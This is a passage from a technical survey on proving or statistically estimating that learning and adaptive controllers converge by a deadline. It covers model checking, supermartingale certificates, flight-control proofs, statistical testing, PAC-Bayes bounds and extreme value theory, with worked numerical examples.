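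The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success may also be wrong for a real language model. Some programs are harder than others, and a model that has failed on a program several times will probably fail again. Suppose q is 0.7 for half of the programs and 0.3 for the rest. Although the average is still 0.5, the chance of missing a 16-attempt deadline rises from about 1% to 12%. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that q may also drift during a run, for instance as the model's context fills up, and propose monitoring it. The published success rates they collect for various models and tasks range from 0.36 to 0.88.

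### Larger models and model checkers

Programs called probabilistic model checkers can carry out such calculations on large models. They also handle Markov decision processes, in which a state offers several possible actions and each action has its own probabilities. These are useful when the probability of some part of the system's behaviour is unknown. To calculate a guaranteed minimum probability of success, the recursion takes the action with the lowest probability of success at every step, so the result holds whichever actions occur. If the engineers know only that the four-stage procedure's success rate stays between 0.3 and 0.5, the guaranteed probability of finishing within 16 attempts is 0.754.

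Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that the leading tools, PRISM and Storm, both use a version of the backward recursion by default. Without a deadline, the recursion has to continue until the numbers stop changing much. Until about ten years ago, popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop, so they could report a result that was still far from the true probability. Newer methods compute a lower and an upper bound and stop when the two are close. A time-bounded property avoids the problem because D rounds of the recursion give the exact answer, apart from rounding error.

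Large models are harder to deal with. According to Brázdil and colleagues, standard value iteration cannot handle models with more than a few million states because it runs out of time or memory. A machine with six state variables, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 10¹² states. Their algorithm samples paths through the model and refines the bounds only along those paths, so for some models it needs to build only a small fraction of the states.

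These calculations also require exact transition probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues consider this reasonable for a formally defined protocol, but less so for a real-world system with difficult dynamics. They also cover the case where the probabilities are unknown and an algorithm can only sample the system, but the answer is then statistical, so δ applies again.

### Neural controllers with faulty actuators

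A neural controller usually responds to continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, so a model of it has infinitely many states. One solution is to divide the continuous space into boxes and treat each box as a single state. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for two standard control problems. The first is holding a pendulum upright, which has two state variables (angle and angular velocity), and the second is balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four. In both cases, the controller is a network with three layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. The randomness comes from the actuators, which carry out a command twice with probability 0.2.

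Such a system can follow only finitely many paths from a single starting state, such as 2⁷, or 128, in seven steps. But there are infinitely many starting states, so Bacci and Parker begin with boxes that cover all of them. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, splits each box until it can prove that the network chooses the same action everywhere in each piece. It then uses interval arithmetic to apply the equations of motion to each whole piece at once, which yields a box certain to contain every possible next state. The pieces of one box may behave differently, and the model has no probabilities for which piece the system is in, so the result is a Markov decision process. Taking the worst choice at each step gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

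For each part of the starting region, Bacci and Parker bounded the probability that the system enters a failure state within seven steps. For some parts of the pendulum's starting region, the bound was zero. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states, which grew to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting boxes to tighten the bounds. The model of the cart and pole had up to 75,000 states. On a desktop computer, the calculation took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart and pole.

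Seven steps is a short horizon, covering 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the cart problem, where each step lasts a fiftieth of a second. The property also differs from convergence because it concerns staying out of failure states rather than reaching a target. The same boxes could give a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target on time if a box counted as having arrived only when it was entirely inside the target and the recursion took the lowest probability at each step. But interval arithmetic tends to enlarge the boxes at every step, so a horizon long enough for convergence would probably need far more boxes. Bacci and Parker list longer horizons as future work.

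### A function that falls on average

Ranking supermartingales make it possible to bound the convergence time without following the system step by step. Computer scientists first used them to prove that programs with random choices terminate. A ranking supermartingale is a function V that gives every state a number that is never negative. Whenever the system is in a state x outside the target, the average value of V after the next step must satisfy

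E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − η

for some fixed η greater than 0. (This η is the guaranteed average fall per step and has nothing to do with the step size of a learning algorithm.)

V works like a budget. The system starts with V(x₀), spends at least η per step on average until it reaches the target, and can never go below zero. In more detail, step j lowers the average of V by at least η times the probability that the system is still outside the target, P(T > j). After n steps the average is therefore at most

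V(x₀) − η × [P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)].

Since the average can't be negative, the sum in brackets is at most V(x₀)/η for every n. As n grows, this sum approaches the mean of T, so E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/η.

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021), Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues applied this argument to neural controllers. They wanted to bound the time to arrival as well as prove eventual arrival, for example to show how soon a speeding self-driving car will slow to the speed limit.

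Suppose V(x₀) = 40 and η = 0.5. The mean convergence time is then at most 80 steps. Engineers can get a deadline from the mean alone by using Markov's inequality, P(T ≥ D) ≤ E[T]/D. To guarantee a miss probability of at most 5%, they need D = 1,600 steps, 20 times the bound on the mean. For a miss probability of at most 10⁻⁹, they need 80 billion steps.

The deadline is much shorter if V can never change by more than some amount c in one step. A form of Azuma's inequality then gives, for any D greater than V(x₀)/η,

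P(T > D) ≤ exp(−(ηD − V(x₀))² / (2Dc²)).

With c = 2 and D = 400, V should fall by 200 on average. In a run that is still outside the target, it has fallen by at most 40, which is at least 160 less than the average. Random changes of at most 2 per step seldom add up to that much in 400 steps, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.0003. A miss probability of 5% requires 228 steps instead of 1,600, and 10⁻⁹ requires 816 instead of 80 billion. At 100 steps a second, 228 and 816 steps correspond to deadlines of about 2.3 and 8.2 seconds.

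The theorem in Lechner and colleagues is slightly weaker than the formula above. It has c + η in place of c, and after a further simplification it gives about 0.008 at 400 steps. The theorem also defines c as the furthest the state can move in one step, but the proof needs a limit on the change in V. If V is steep, a small movement of the state can change V a lot, so using the furthest movement as c could give a miss probability that is far too low. Multiplying the furthest movement by V's steepest slope gives a safe value for c.

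The four-stage procedure shows how loose these bounds can be, because its exact probabilities are known. Let V be the number of stages still to pass. It falls by 0.5 per attempt on average, so the bound on the mean number of attempts is 4/0.5 = 8, which equals the true mean. The probability of missing a deadline of 16 attempts is 1.1%, but Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 50%. Azuma's inequality gives 13.5% even in its best form, which uses the fact that V always falls by either 0 or 1.

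The loose bound errs on the safe side, but engineers could reject a controller that is fast enough because of it. The bound is also sensitive to rare events, because c must be at least as large as the largest change that can ever occur in one step. If a very rare gust could raise V by 40 in a single step, c would have to be at least 40, and the formula would give a miss probability of 98% at 400 steps.

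### Learning V and checking it over a grid

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard for a system with a neural controller, so Lechner and colleagues train a second network to act as V. The training penalises this network wherever V doesn't fall enough, estimating the average fall from sampled next states. A separate program, the verifier, then tries to prove that V falls everywhere outside the target. If it finds states where V doesn't fall, these are used as counterexamples for further training, and the loop continues until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

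The verifier can't examine infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point x it requires

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π limit how steeply V, the equations of motion and the controller, respectively, can change. The extra margin τK covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a state within τ of it changes V(x) by at most τL_V and the average next value by at most τL_V L_f (L_π + 1). These two limits add up to τK, so if V falls by more than τK at every grid point, it also falls at every state in between. For example, if L_f and L_π are 1 and L_V is 10, then K is 30. With a mesh of τ = 0.01, V must then fall by more than 0.3 at each grid point. A finer mesh reduces the required fall but has more points to check.

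The verifier must also prove a bound on the average of V, because sampling is good enough for training but gives only a statistical estimate. It divides the range of possible noise into cells, uses interval arithmetic to find an upper limit on V in each cell, and combines these limits into an upper bound on the average. In a test on 100 random states of a pendulum, the bound approached the true average as the number of cells grew.

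Lechner and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each with two state variables. One was an artificial system with linear dynamics and a limited control input, and the other was a pendulum with random noise. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 units, and V had one. The first system took four rounds of training and checking, or 559 seconds in total, with a mesh of 0.002. The pendulum took two rounds, or 176 seconds, with a mesh of 0.01. The paper plots contours of the upper bound on the pendulum's mean convergence time, which go up to 18 steps. By Markov's inequality, a state on the outermost contour would need a deadline of 360 steps to guarantee a miss probability of at most 5%.

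The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the pendulum's region and mesh, simple geometry shows that the grid needs at least about 2,000 points. With six variables, it would need about 16 billion. Describing the motion of a rigid aircraft usually takes 12 variables, and the grid would then need more than 10²⁰ points. A computer that checked a million points a second would take over seven million years to check them all.

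An online learner is harder still because its parameters are part of its state, so a network with 1,000 adjustable weights adds 1,000 variables to the model. This is why the experiments so far have used frozen controllers.

In *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (2023), Žikelić reduces the computation somewhat by refining the grid only around counterexamples, but the computation still grows exponentially. Žikelić also trains the controller and V together, so that training can change a controller that is hard to verify. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) also describes how to learn controllers that come with a proof.

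More recent work tries to avoid the separate check. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that verifying networks after training limits the size of system that existing methods can handle, so it builds the conditions on V into the training. It treats systems that change continuously in time, for which *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) had developed a version of the theory. For these systems, the condition on V involves second derivatives, so networks of the popular ReLU units, whose outputs have sharp corners, are unsuitable.

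Reinforcement learning may already produce a function close to a ranking supermartingale. If a controller loses one point for every step outside the target, with no discounting, its expected total loss from a state is the mean number of steps it needs to reach the target. That mean is a ranking supermartingale with η = 1, because after one step the system has on average one step fewer to go. Controllers often learn an estimate of this expected loss, called a value function, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies how to use value functions as proofs. The estimate still needs checking, since a small error could violate the ranking condition at some states.

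### Reaching the target without entering danger

The theorem in Lechner and colleagues assumes that the system never leaves the region the grid covers and that it stays in the target after entering it. An aircraft might meet neither condition. It could enter an unrecoverable attitude before reaching the target, or a gust could push it out of the target after it arrives.

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a function V, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, that deals with the first problem. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), it must fall by at least η per step on average. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most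 a 1 − p chance of ever reaching 1/(1 − p). Therefore, with probability at least p, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state.

This guarantee has no deadline, but the budget argument supplies one. The mean time until the system either reaches the target or V climbs to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1/η. The probability that the system has not safely reached the target by step D is therefore at most

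(1 − p) + 1/(ηD).

With p = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the probability of missing a deadline of 10,000 steps is at most 2%. A longer deadline cannot reduce this bound below 1%, because its first term covers runs that may enter an unsafe state.

### The noise model

All of these averages depend on the probability distribution of the noise, so engineers must know that distribution to use the methods. Chatterjee and colleagues also require the noise to be drawn independently at every step, with components that are independent of each other. In both experiments by Lechner and colleagues, the noise had a triangular distribution centred on zero, so disturbances above a certain size could not occur.

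The size of η determines how much error in the noise model a proof can tolerate. In the earlier example, V falls by 0.5 per step on average and can't change by more than 2. Suppose one step in ten has noise that the model leaves out, and that this noise always raises V by 2, which is the worst case. The average fall is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25, and the bound on the mean doubles from 80 steps to 160. If one step in five has such noise, the average fall is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger η therefore allows for more error in the noise model as well as giving a shorter bound, so engineers should probably ask for η along with the deadline.

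Real disturbances, such as gusts, may also last for more than one step. Engineers can model this by making the wind speed part of the state, but every added variable multiplies the number of grid points. They can also leave some transition probabilities dependent on unknown parameters. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with Markov decision processes of this kind. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking supermartingale proofs while the system runs.

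### Adaptive flight control without probabilities

If the probability of each kind of damage is unknown, engineers can assume a limit on the damage's effects and prove that the controller can handle any effects within that limit. *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Tiwari, 2010) did this for a neural-network controller based on the one NASA was testing on a modified F-15.

For each axis of rotation, let e be the difference between the rotation rate the pilot wants and the actual rate, and let z be the error accumulated over time. A conventional controller corrects both, with gains Kp and Ki, and the network adds a correction to cancel the effect of the damage. If u is what remains of the damage after the network's correction, then

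rate of change of e = −Kp e − Ki z + u, and rate of change of z = e.

Tiwari looked for a function of the form V = e² + bz² that keeps falling while the error is large. A computer algebra program called QEPCAD searched for values of b and the other constants that make this true for all e and z. If b = Ki, the terms containing z cancel, and V changes at a rate of −2Kp e² + 2eu. As long as u² stays at or below 1, V then falls at a rate of at least 1 whenever e² is above 1. The paper concludes that the error always eventually returns to that limit, whatever the damage and the network's initial weights. (The printed value, b = 10, matches none of the three axes, for which the listed gains give Ki = 12.25, 6.25 and 4. The proof works if b equals Ki for each axis.)

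Tiwari doesn't state a deadline, but one follows from the argument, because V would be a ranking function if the randomness were removed. If e starts at 3 and z at 0, V starts at 9. V is still at least 1 when the error reaches the limit, so the error gets there within 8 units of time. The limit may be too loose to be of much use. In the paper's simulation of a damaged aircraft without adaptation, the roll rate stayed within about 0.2 of zero, and an error of 1 in the same units would be five times that.

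The result also assumes that the network's correction is always accurate enough, which is much of what a convergence proof was supposed to show. Tiwari tried to remove this assumption by proving that the error falls below a fixed multiple of u for every u, but used QEPCAD to find that no choice of constants works, because V can fall arbitrarily slowly. The weaker statement that e² drops to 0.05u² in the limit does hold, but it doesn't bound how long the drop takes. A third proof showed that the combined system of aircraft and network is stable, provided that the damage and the network's basis functions (the functions of its inputs that the weights multiply) don't change. Tiwari calls the condition on the basis functions a strong assumption.

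Other adaptive controllers first estimate how the damaged aircraft behaves, often with recursive least squares, which updates its estimate after every measurement. Tiwari constructed a case in which this method never converges. If the initial estimate is zero and every measurement is perpendicular to the vector of true parameters, the measurements contain no information about how large the parameters are, and the error stays at 100%. Random variations of 0.1% in the data were enough to start the learning, but the estimate was still 10% off after 10,000 updates, which take 100 seconds at 100 updates a second.

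Tiwari found that the data in the NASA models of these controllers were almost perpendicular, as in the example, and that the learning converged poorly in simulation. Multiplying all the data by a large constant made the learning converge faster. The algorithm balances new measurements against its initial guess, and scaling up the data gives the measurements more weight.

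## Estimating the probability from repeated runs

Engineers can also estimate the miss probability by running the system many times and counting the missed deadlines. They don't need to prove a theorem or know any transition probabilities. The system can be a black box, as long as somebody can set up realistic episodes and tell whether each run converged on time.

### Counting missed deadlines

If each run misses the deadline with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all finish on time is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system right at the limit should have at most a δ chance of passing the test, so n must satisfy (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

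n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

At 95% confidence, an ε of 0.001 requires 2,995 runs without a miss, and an ε of 10⁻⁹ requires about three billion. At one run a second, the first takes 50 minutes and the second takes 95 years. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs than reducing ε does. Going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of runs by only 2.3.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and sample operating conditions in the proportions that occur in service. Test plans can easily break this assumption. Suppose a team simulates ten kinds of aileron damage with 300 noise sequences each and gets 3,000 clean runs. The noise sequences may be independent, but the test covers only ten kinds of damage. If one kind in ten always made the controller miss its deadline, a random choice of ten would include none of the bad ones 35% of the time. An online learner must also start every run with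 only the knowledge it would have in service, because anything it retains from earlier runs may speed up later ones.

When some runs miss, the upper limit on the miss probability is the value at which so few misses would have only a δ chance of occurring. For ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence, the number of runs needed grows as follows:

| Misses observed | Runs needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
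| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,290 |
| 5 | 10,510 |
| 10 | 16,960 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 runs, sees one miss and then continues to 4,740, a system right at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

### Bayesian and sequential tests

Statistical model checking checks a stated property on random runs of a system. Some of its tests are Bayesian. They start with a prior, a probability distribution describing the tester's initial beliefs about the success rate, and update it after every run. If the prior treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after K successes in a row the probability that the true rate is below c is c^(K+1).

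For c = 0.95 and 90 successes, this probability is 0.0094, so the odds are about 105 to 1 that the system succeeds at least 95% of the time. The zero-miss formula also gives 90 runs for a 95% success rate at 99% confidence. The two methods agree because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding only one successful run.

Testers often express the result as a Bayes factor, which is the odds after the test divided by the odds before it. Harold Jeffreys, who introduced the method, regarded a factor above 100 as decisive. Under the uniform prior, the odds of a success rate of at least 95% are 1 to 19 before any run. A factor of 100 therefore takes only 35 successes, and 90 successes give a factor of about 2,000. Testers who require about 90 successes for a "Bayes factor" of 100 are applying the threshold to the odds after the test. This seems the better choice for safety work, because after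 35 successes there is still a 16% probability that the rate is below 95%.

The choice of prior can greatly change the number of runs needed. With a uniform prior, 298 runs without a failure give a 95% probability that the success rate is at least 99%. A more pessimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen one failure, raises the number of runs to about 470.

Sequential tests save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses an acceptable miss probability, say 0.0001, and an unacceptable one, such as 0.001. After each run, the tester updates the ratio of the data's probability under the unacceptable value to its probability under the acceptable one. A miss multiplies the ratio by 10, and a run on time multiplies it by about 0.9991. To limit the chance of each kind of wrong decision to about 5%,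 the tester rejects the system when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

The sequential test rejects bad systems quickly. It rejects any system that misses two deadlines in the first 1,800 runs, and a system that misses 1% of its deadlines will typically have two misses after about 200 runs. A good system needs at least 3,270 runs to pass, slightly more than the 2,995 of the zero-miss test. But the sequential test fails a system with a miss probability of 0.0001 only about 5% of the time, compared with about 26% for the zero-miss test.

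### Controllers whose software runs late

In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous System Controllers Under Timing Uncertainties*, Ghosh, Hobbs and colleagues used a Bayesian test on controllers that sometimes fail to compute a command in time. Each computation has its own deadline, the next sampling instant. If a computation misses its deadline, the actuator either repeats the previous command or applies zero, and the scheduler either kills the late job or lets it finish and skips the next one.

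The paper analyzes how far such lateness can push a machine from its nominal trajectory, the path it follows when every computation is on time. This matters for convergence because if the nominal trajectory is inside the target set at the deadline D by a margin larger than the deviation, the actual machine is inside the set too.

Checking every pattern of late and punctual computations is impossible, because 150 time steps with at most three late ones in a row allow more than 10⁴² patterns. The algorithm therefore simulates 50 random patterns and takes the largest deviation, plus a small margin, as its first guess at a bound. It then simulates about 1,290 new patterns. If all of them stay within the bound, the algorithm accepts it. If one exceeds it, the algorithm raises the bound to just above that deviation and starts another round. Acceptance means that at least 99% of random patterns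 stay within the bound, with an error probability of about 2.4 in a million under the uniform prior.

Ghosh and colleagues tried the statistical method on four small linear systems and compared it with a calculation that bounds every possible pattern. For an electric steering system that repeats the last command and skips the next job, the statistical method gave a bound of 4.57 in 1.8 seconds, while the calculation gave 8.88 in 178 seconds. For a model racing car under the same policy, the statistical method took about three seconds, while the calculation had not finished after an hour.

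The paper calls its bounds tighter, but they may not hold for every allowed pattern. For the steering system, up to 1% of patterns may exceed the paper's bound of 4.57, whereas the bound of 8.88 holds for all of them. In 50 repetitions for the racing car, the accepted bound averaged 18.53 with a standard deviation of 1.34, so some repetitions must have accepted bounds that patterns found in other repetitions would exceed. The 99% figure also depends on treating all allowed patterns as equally likely. This assumption makes about 43% of computations late, probably far more than on most real computers, but it also makes the most damaging patterns very rare. On a real computer, whatever delays one computation may well delay the next few, so those patterns could be more common.

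### From sampled problems to new ones

An optimiser inside a controller solves a stream of similar problems, and engineers can treat each one as a run. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, count a miss when the error is still above a chosen tolerance after k iterations. If a fraction q of N sampled problems miss, then with confidence 1 − δ the miss probability p on a new problem satisfies

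q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(2/δ)/N.

The left side measures how far apart q and p are, and a computer can easily find the largest p that satisfies the inequality. If there are no misses, the inequality reduces to the zero-miss formula with δ/2 in place of δ.

The paper uses a δ of 0.0001 for each such bound. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss probability is 63% with 10 problems, 9.4% with 100, and just under 1% with 1,000. A guarantee for 99% of problems therefore needs all 1,000 sampled problems to succeed, so the slowest one in effect determines the number of iterations.

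These guarantees are still far more useful than worst-case ones. For a filter that tracks a vehicle from noisy data, 99% of problems are guaranteed to reach a tolerance of 0.01 within 162 iterations, compared with 150 observed and a worst-case bound of 64 million. For a quadcopter following a path, the guarantee is 1,995 iterations, compared with 1,504 observed and a worst-case bound of 83 million. When the tolerance was ten times stricter, the guarantee rose to 19,364, about three times the observed 6,370. Sambharya and Stellato suggest using whichever bound is better, statistical or worst-case, because only a worst-case bound can bring the miss probability to zero.

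Each problem a quadcopter solves in flight closely resembles the one before, so the problems aren't independent. Sambharya and Stellato restore independence by pooling problems from many simulated flights and drawing from the pool at random. The guarantee then covers a random problem from the pool, not a whole flight. With 100 problems per flight and a miss probability of 1%, the chance of at least one miss in a flight could be as low as 1%, if 1% of flights miss on every problem, or as high as 100%, if every flight has exactly one miss. Engineers who want a guarantee per flight should count each flight as one run.

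The optimiser's starting point can also break independence. Controllers often start the optimiser from the solution to the previous problem, which makes successive runs dependent. In the quadcopter tests, the optimiser instead started from the solution to the most similar problem in a fixed library of 1,000.

Park, Ranjan and Stellato (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine sampled runs with worst-case theory. They consider every distribution of problems within a chosen distance of the sample and compute the worst result any of them could produce. When the distance is zero, the result is the sample average, and as the distance grows, the result approaches the worst-case bound. The method can bound the average error over the worst fraction α of problems. If that average is below the tolerance after D iterations, at most a fraction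 α of problems miss the deadline, so α can serve as ε. This guarantee depends on the distance the engineers choose. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) applies distributional robustness to the design of the optimiser.

### When the system has learned from the test problems

All these bounds assume that nobody used the test problems to build the system. Suppose engineers try 1,000 settings of an optimiser on the same problems and keep one that never missed the deadline. Even if every setting is unsafe, one may pass by luck. To allow for this, they can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number of problems needed for ε = 0.001 from 2,995 to about 9,900.

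A learned optimiser has infinitely many possible settings, so dividing δ by their number doesn't work. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace that number with a measure of how much the training data influenced the choice of settings. Before training, the engineers fix a prior distribution over the settings. Training produces a new distribution, ρ, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far ρ is from the prior. If the prior treats 1,000 settings as equally likely and training picks one, KL is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Dividing δ by 1,000 adds the same amount to ln(1/δ).

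Ochs and Sucker, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, apply such a bound to the convergence time, which they call the stopping time. They cut it off at a maximum budget t_max, so that a run that has not converged by then counts as t_max. With confidence 1 − δ,

mean time on new problems ≤ mean time on the N training problems + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ t_max²/(2N).

Both means are averaged over settings drawn from ρ. The second term on the right accounts for having learned from the data and for the required confidence. The third accounts for chance variation in the sample and shrinks as N grows. The engineers choose the positive number λ in advance to balance these two terms. With the best λ, they add up to t_max × √(2(KL + ln(1/δ))/N). For a budget of 500 iterations, 1,000 training problems, a KL of 6.9 and 95% confidence, this is about 70 iterations. Reducing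 it to 7 would take 100,000 problems.

Without the cut-off, no finite sample could bound the mean. If the optimiser never converged on one problem in a million, the mean would be infinite, and 1,000 training problems would almost certainly not include that problem. With a cut-off of 500, such problems add at most 0.0005 iterations to the mean. Ochs and Sucker describe the cut-off as a requirement of the theorem, not a conceptual limitation. But it removes the runs that matter most for a deadline, because a run that needs 501 iterations counts the same as one that never ends.

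The experiments covered five kinds of problem: minimising quadratic functions with 200 variables, restoring images, recovering sparse signals, training a small neural network on all its data, and training it on random batches of five examples. On the quadratic problems, the optimiser took fewer than 300 iterations on average out of a budget of 500, and the bound on that average was reasonably close. The bounds on mean time were informative for the other problems too. In every case for which the paper compares them, the mean was well above the median, because a few hard problems took much longer than the rest. When the optimiser trained the neural network on all its data, a substantial share of the tasks didn't converge within the budget.

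A mean under 300 is weak evidence about a deadline of 500, because by Markov's inequality up to 60% of runs could still miss it. Another theorem in the same paper is better suited to safety because it bounds the probability of any chosen event, such as a missed deadline. If no training problem misses the deadline and λ is large, the bound on the miss probability is about (KL + ln(1/δ))/N, which is the zero-miss formula with KL added. With a KL of 6.9, ε = 0.001 again requires about 9,900 problems.

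Large networks can make the KL term so big that the guarantee is useless. Sambharya and Stellato trained several optimisers to recover sparse signals in 10 iterations, using 50,000 training problems. For one with 50 adjustable numbers, the guaranteed error on 90% of problems was −39 decibels, close to the observed −41. (Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in squared error.) An older design with almost four million weights had a guarantee of 0 decibels, meaning an error as large as the signal. Its observed error was also poor, at −1.3 decibels, so the guarantee was not far off. Engineers can avoid the KL term by testing the finished, frozen optimiser on fresh problems, which is probably the better option when new problems are easy to generate.

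### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible amount of testing can show the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure, and one failure is hardly enough for a good estimate.

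The two NASA researchers also considered fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data on six programs, in which each repair reduced the failure rate by a roughly constant factor. For one program the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years. Even then, nobody could check that the trend still held at such low rates.

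Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian reasoning. Under a uniform prior, after n clean runs the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about 50%. A thousand clean runs therefore support a prediction about roughly the next thousand, and anyone who claims far more is relying mostly on what they believed before the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that science can justify "relatively modest".

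### Ways around the limit

If ailerons fail once in a million flight hours, an ε of 0.001 for the relearning controller keeps late relearning below one case per billion hours. At 10 seconds each, the 2,995 runs take a little over eight hours. In Butler and Finelli's formula, test time is proportional to how often the system receives an input, so systems with infrequent inputs need less testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with 10 inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one with a single input a month needs 16 days. They doubt that this helps much, since systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one and somebody has to check the answers. However, a convergence criterion is usually quick to check, and relearning episodes are rare. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise holds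 that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

Designers can also relax the requirement on the learner by adding a fallback controller. If the learner misses its deadline once in 1,000 episodes, the fallback fails once in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 100,000 episodes. But the damage that makes the learner late may well make the fallback fail too. Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

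The key figure is how often the fallback fails in episodes where the learner was late. Showing that this rate is below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 late episodes, which take about 299,000 runs to collect. Testing the whole system directly for a miss probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about 299,600 runs, so splitting up the test saves almost no runs.

Rare-event simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by deliberately simulating the conditions that make the learner late. Suppose severe damage occurs in one episode in 10,000, and the learner misses the deadline in 1% of those episodes and never otherwise. The overall miss probability is then one in a million, and ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs to measure it to within about 10%. Simulating only severe damage gives about 100 misses in 10,000 runs, and multiplying their frequency by 1/10,000 gives the same estimate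 with the same accuracy. Importance sampling generalises this method by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weighting each run to correct for the difference.

Another method, splitting, saves the state of runs that have begun to go badly and restarts many copies of each with new random noise. If a run must go through nine stages to miss the deadline, each with probability 0.1, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 copies per stage, 9,000 partial runs can estimate it with a relative standard error of roughly 28%, if the copies are nearly independent.

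These methods require engineers to know which conditions are dangerous. In the damage example, the estimate is right only if mild damage never makes the learner miss its deadline. Showing by ordinary testing that mild damage adds less than one in a million to the probability of missing the deadline would take another three million runs. The methods also rely on the simulator in the conditions for which engineers have the least flight data. A simulator that slightly understates the effects of severe damage can change an estimate of 10⁻⁹ far more than sampling error can.

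Engineers can combine test results with earlier evidence. Suppose a proof and a design review make them 90% sure that a fallback never misses its deadline, and they think that otherwise it misses one in 1,000. After 2,995 clean runs, they can be 99.4% sure that it never misses. If the alternative is instead one miss in 100 million, the same runs leave them 90% sure, and their confidence still comes from the proof and the review. In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use such a belief in a system with two channels, here the learner and the fallback. Whether the fallback is perfect doesn't vary between episodes, so the chance that both channels fail is at most the learner's miss probability multiplied by the probability that the fallback is imperfect. If those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.006, the bound is six in a million. This method doesn't assume that the two channels fail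 independently, but the engineers still have to justify their initial 90%.

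## Predicting the slowest runs from the tail of the data

Counting missed deadlines ignores how long each run took. If the deadline is 20 seconds, 300 runs that all finish within 11 seconds give the same upper limit on the miss probability as 300 runs whose slowest took 19.9 seconds, although the second system is much closer to missing. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, instead fits a curve to the times of the slowest runs and extends it to times longer than any observed.

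### Fitting a curve to the tail

The engineer picks a high threshold u and keeps only the runs slower than u. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, then for a wide class of distributions the excess time T − u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as u rises. The miss probability is then

P(T > D) = P(T > u) × (1 + ξ(D − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

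The first factor is the share of runs slower than u, which the engineer can count. The scale σ describes how far past u the slow runs typically go, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the second factor becomes exp(−(D − u)/σ). A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very slow runs remain fairly likely, and when ξ is 1 or more, even the mean is infinite. A negative ξ means that no run can take longer than u + σ/|ξ|.

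Suppose u is 10 seconds, 5% of runs are slower than that, σ is 1 second and the deadline is 20 seconds:

| ξ | Miss probability | Time exceeded once in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 13.6 s |
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.2 s |
| 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 28.2 s |

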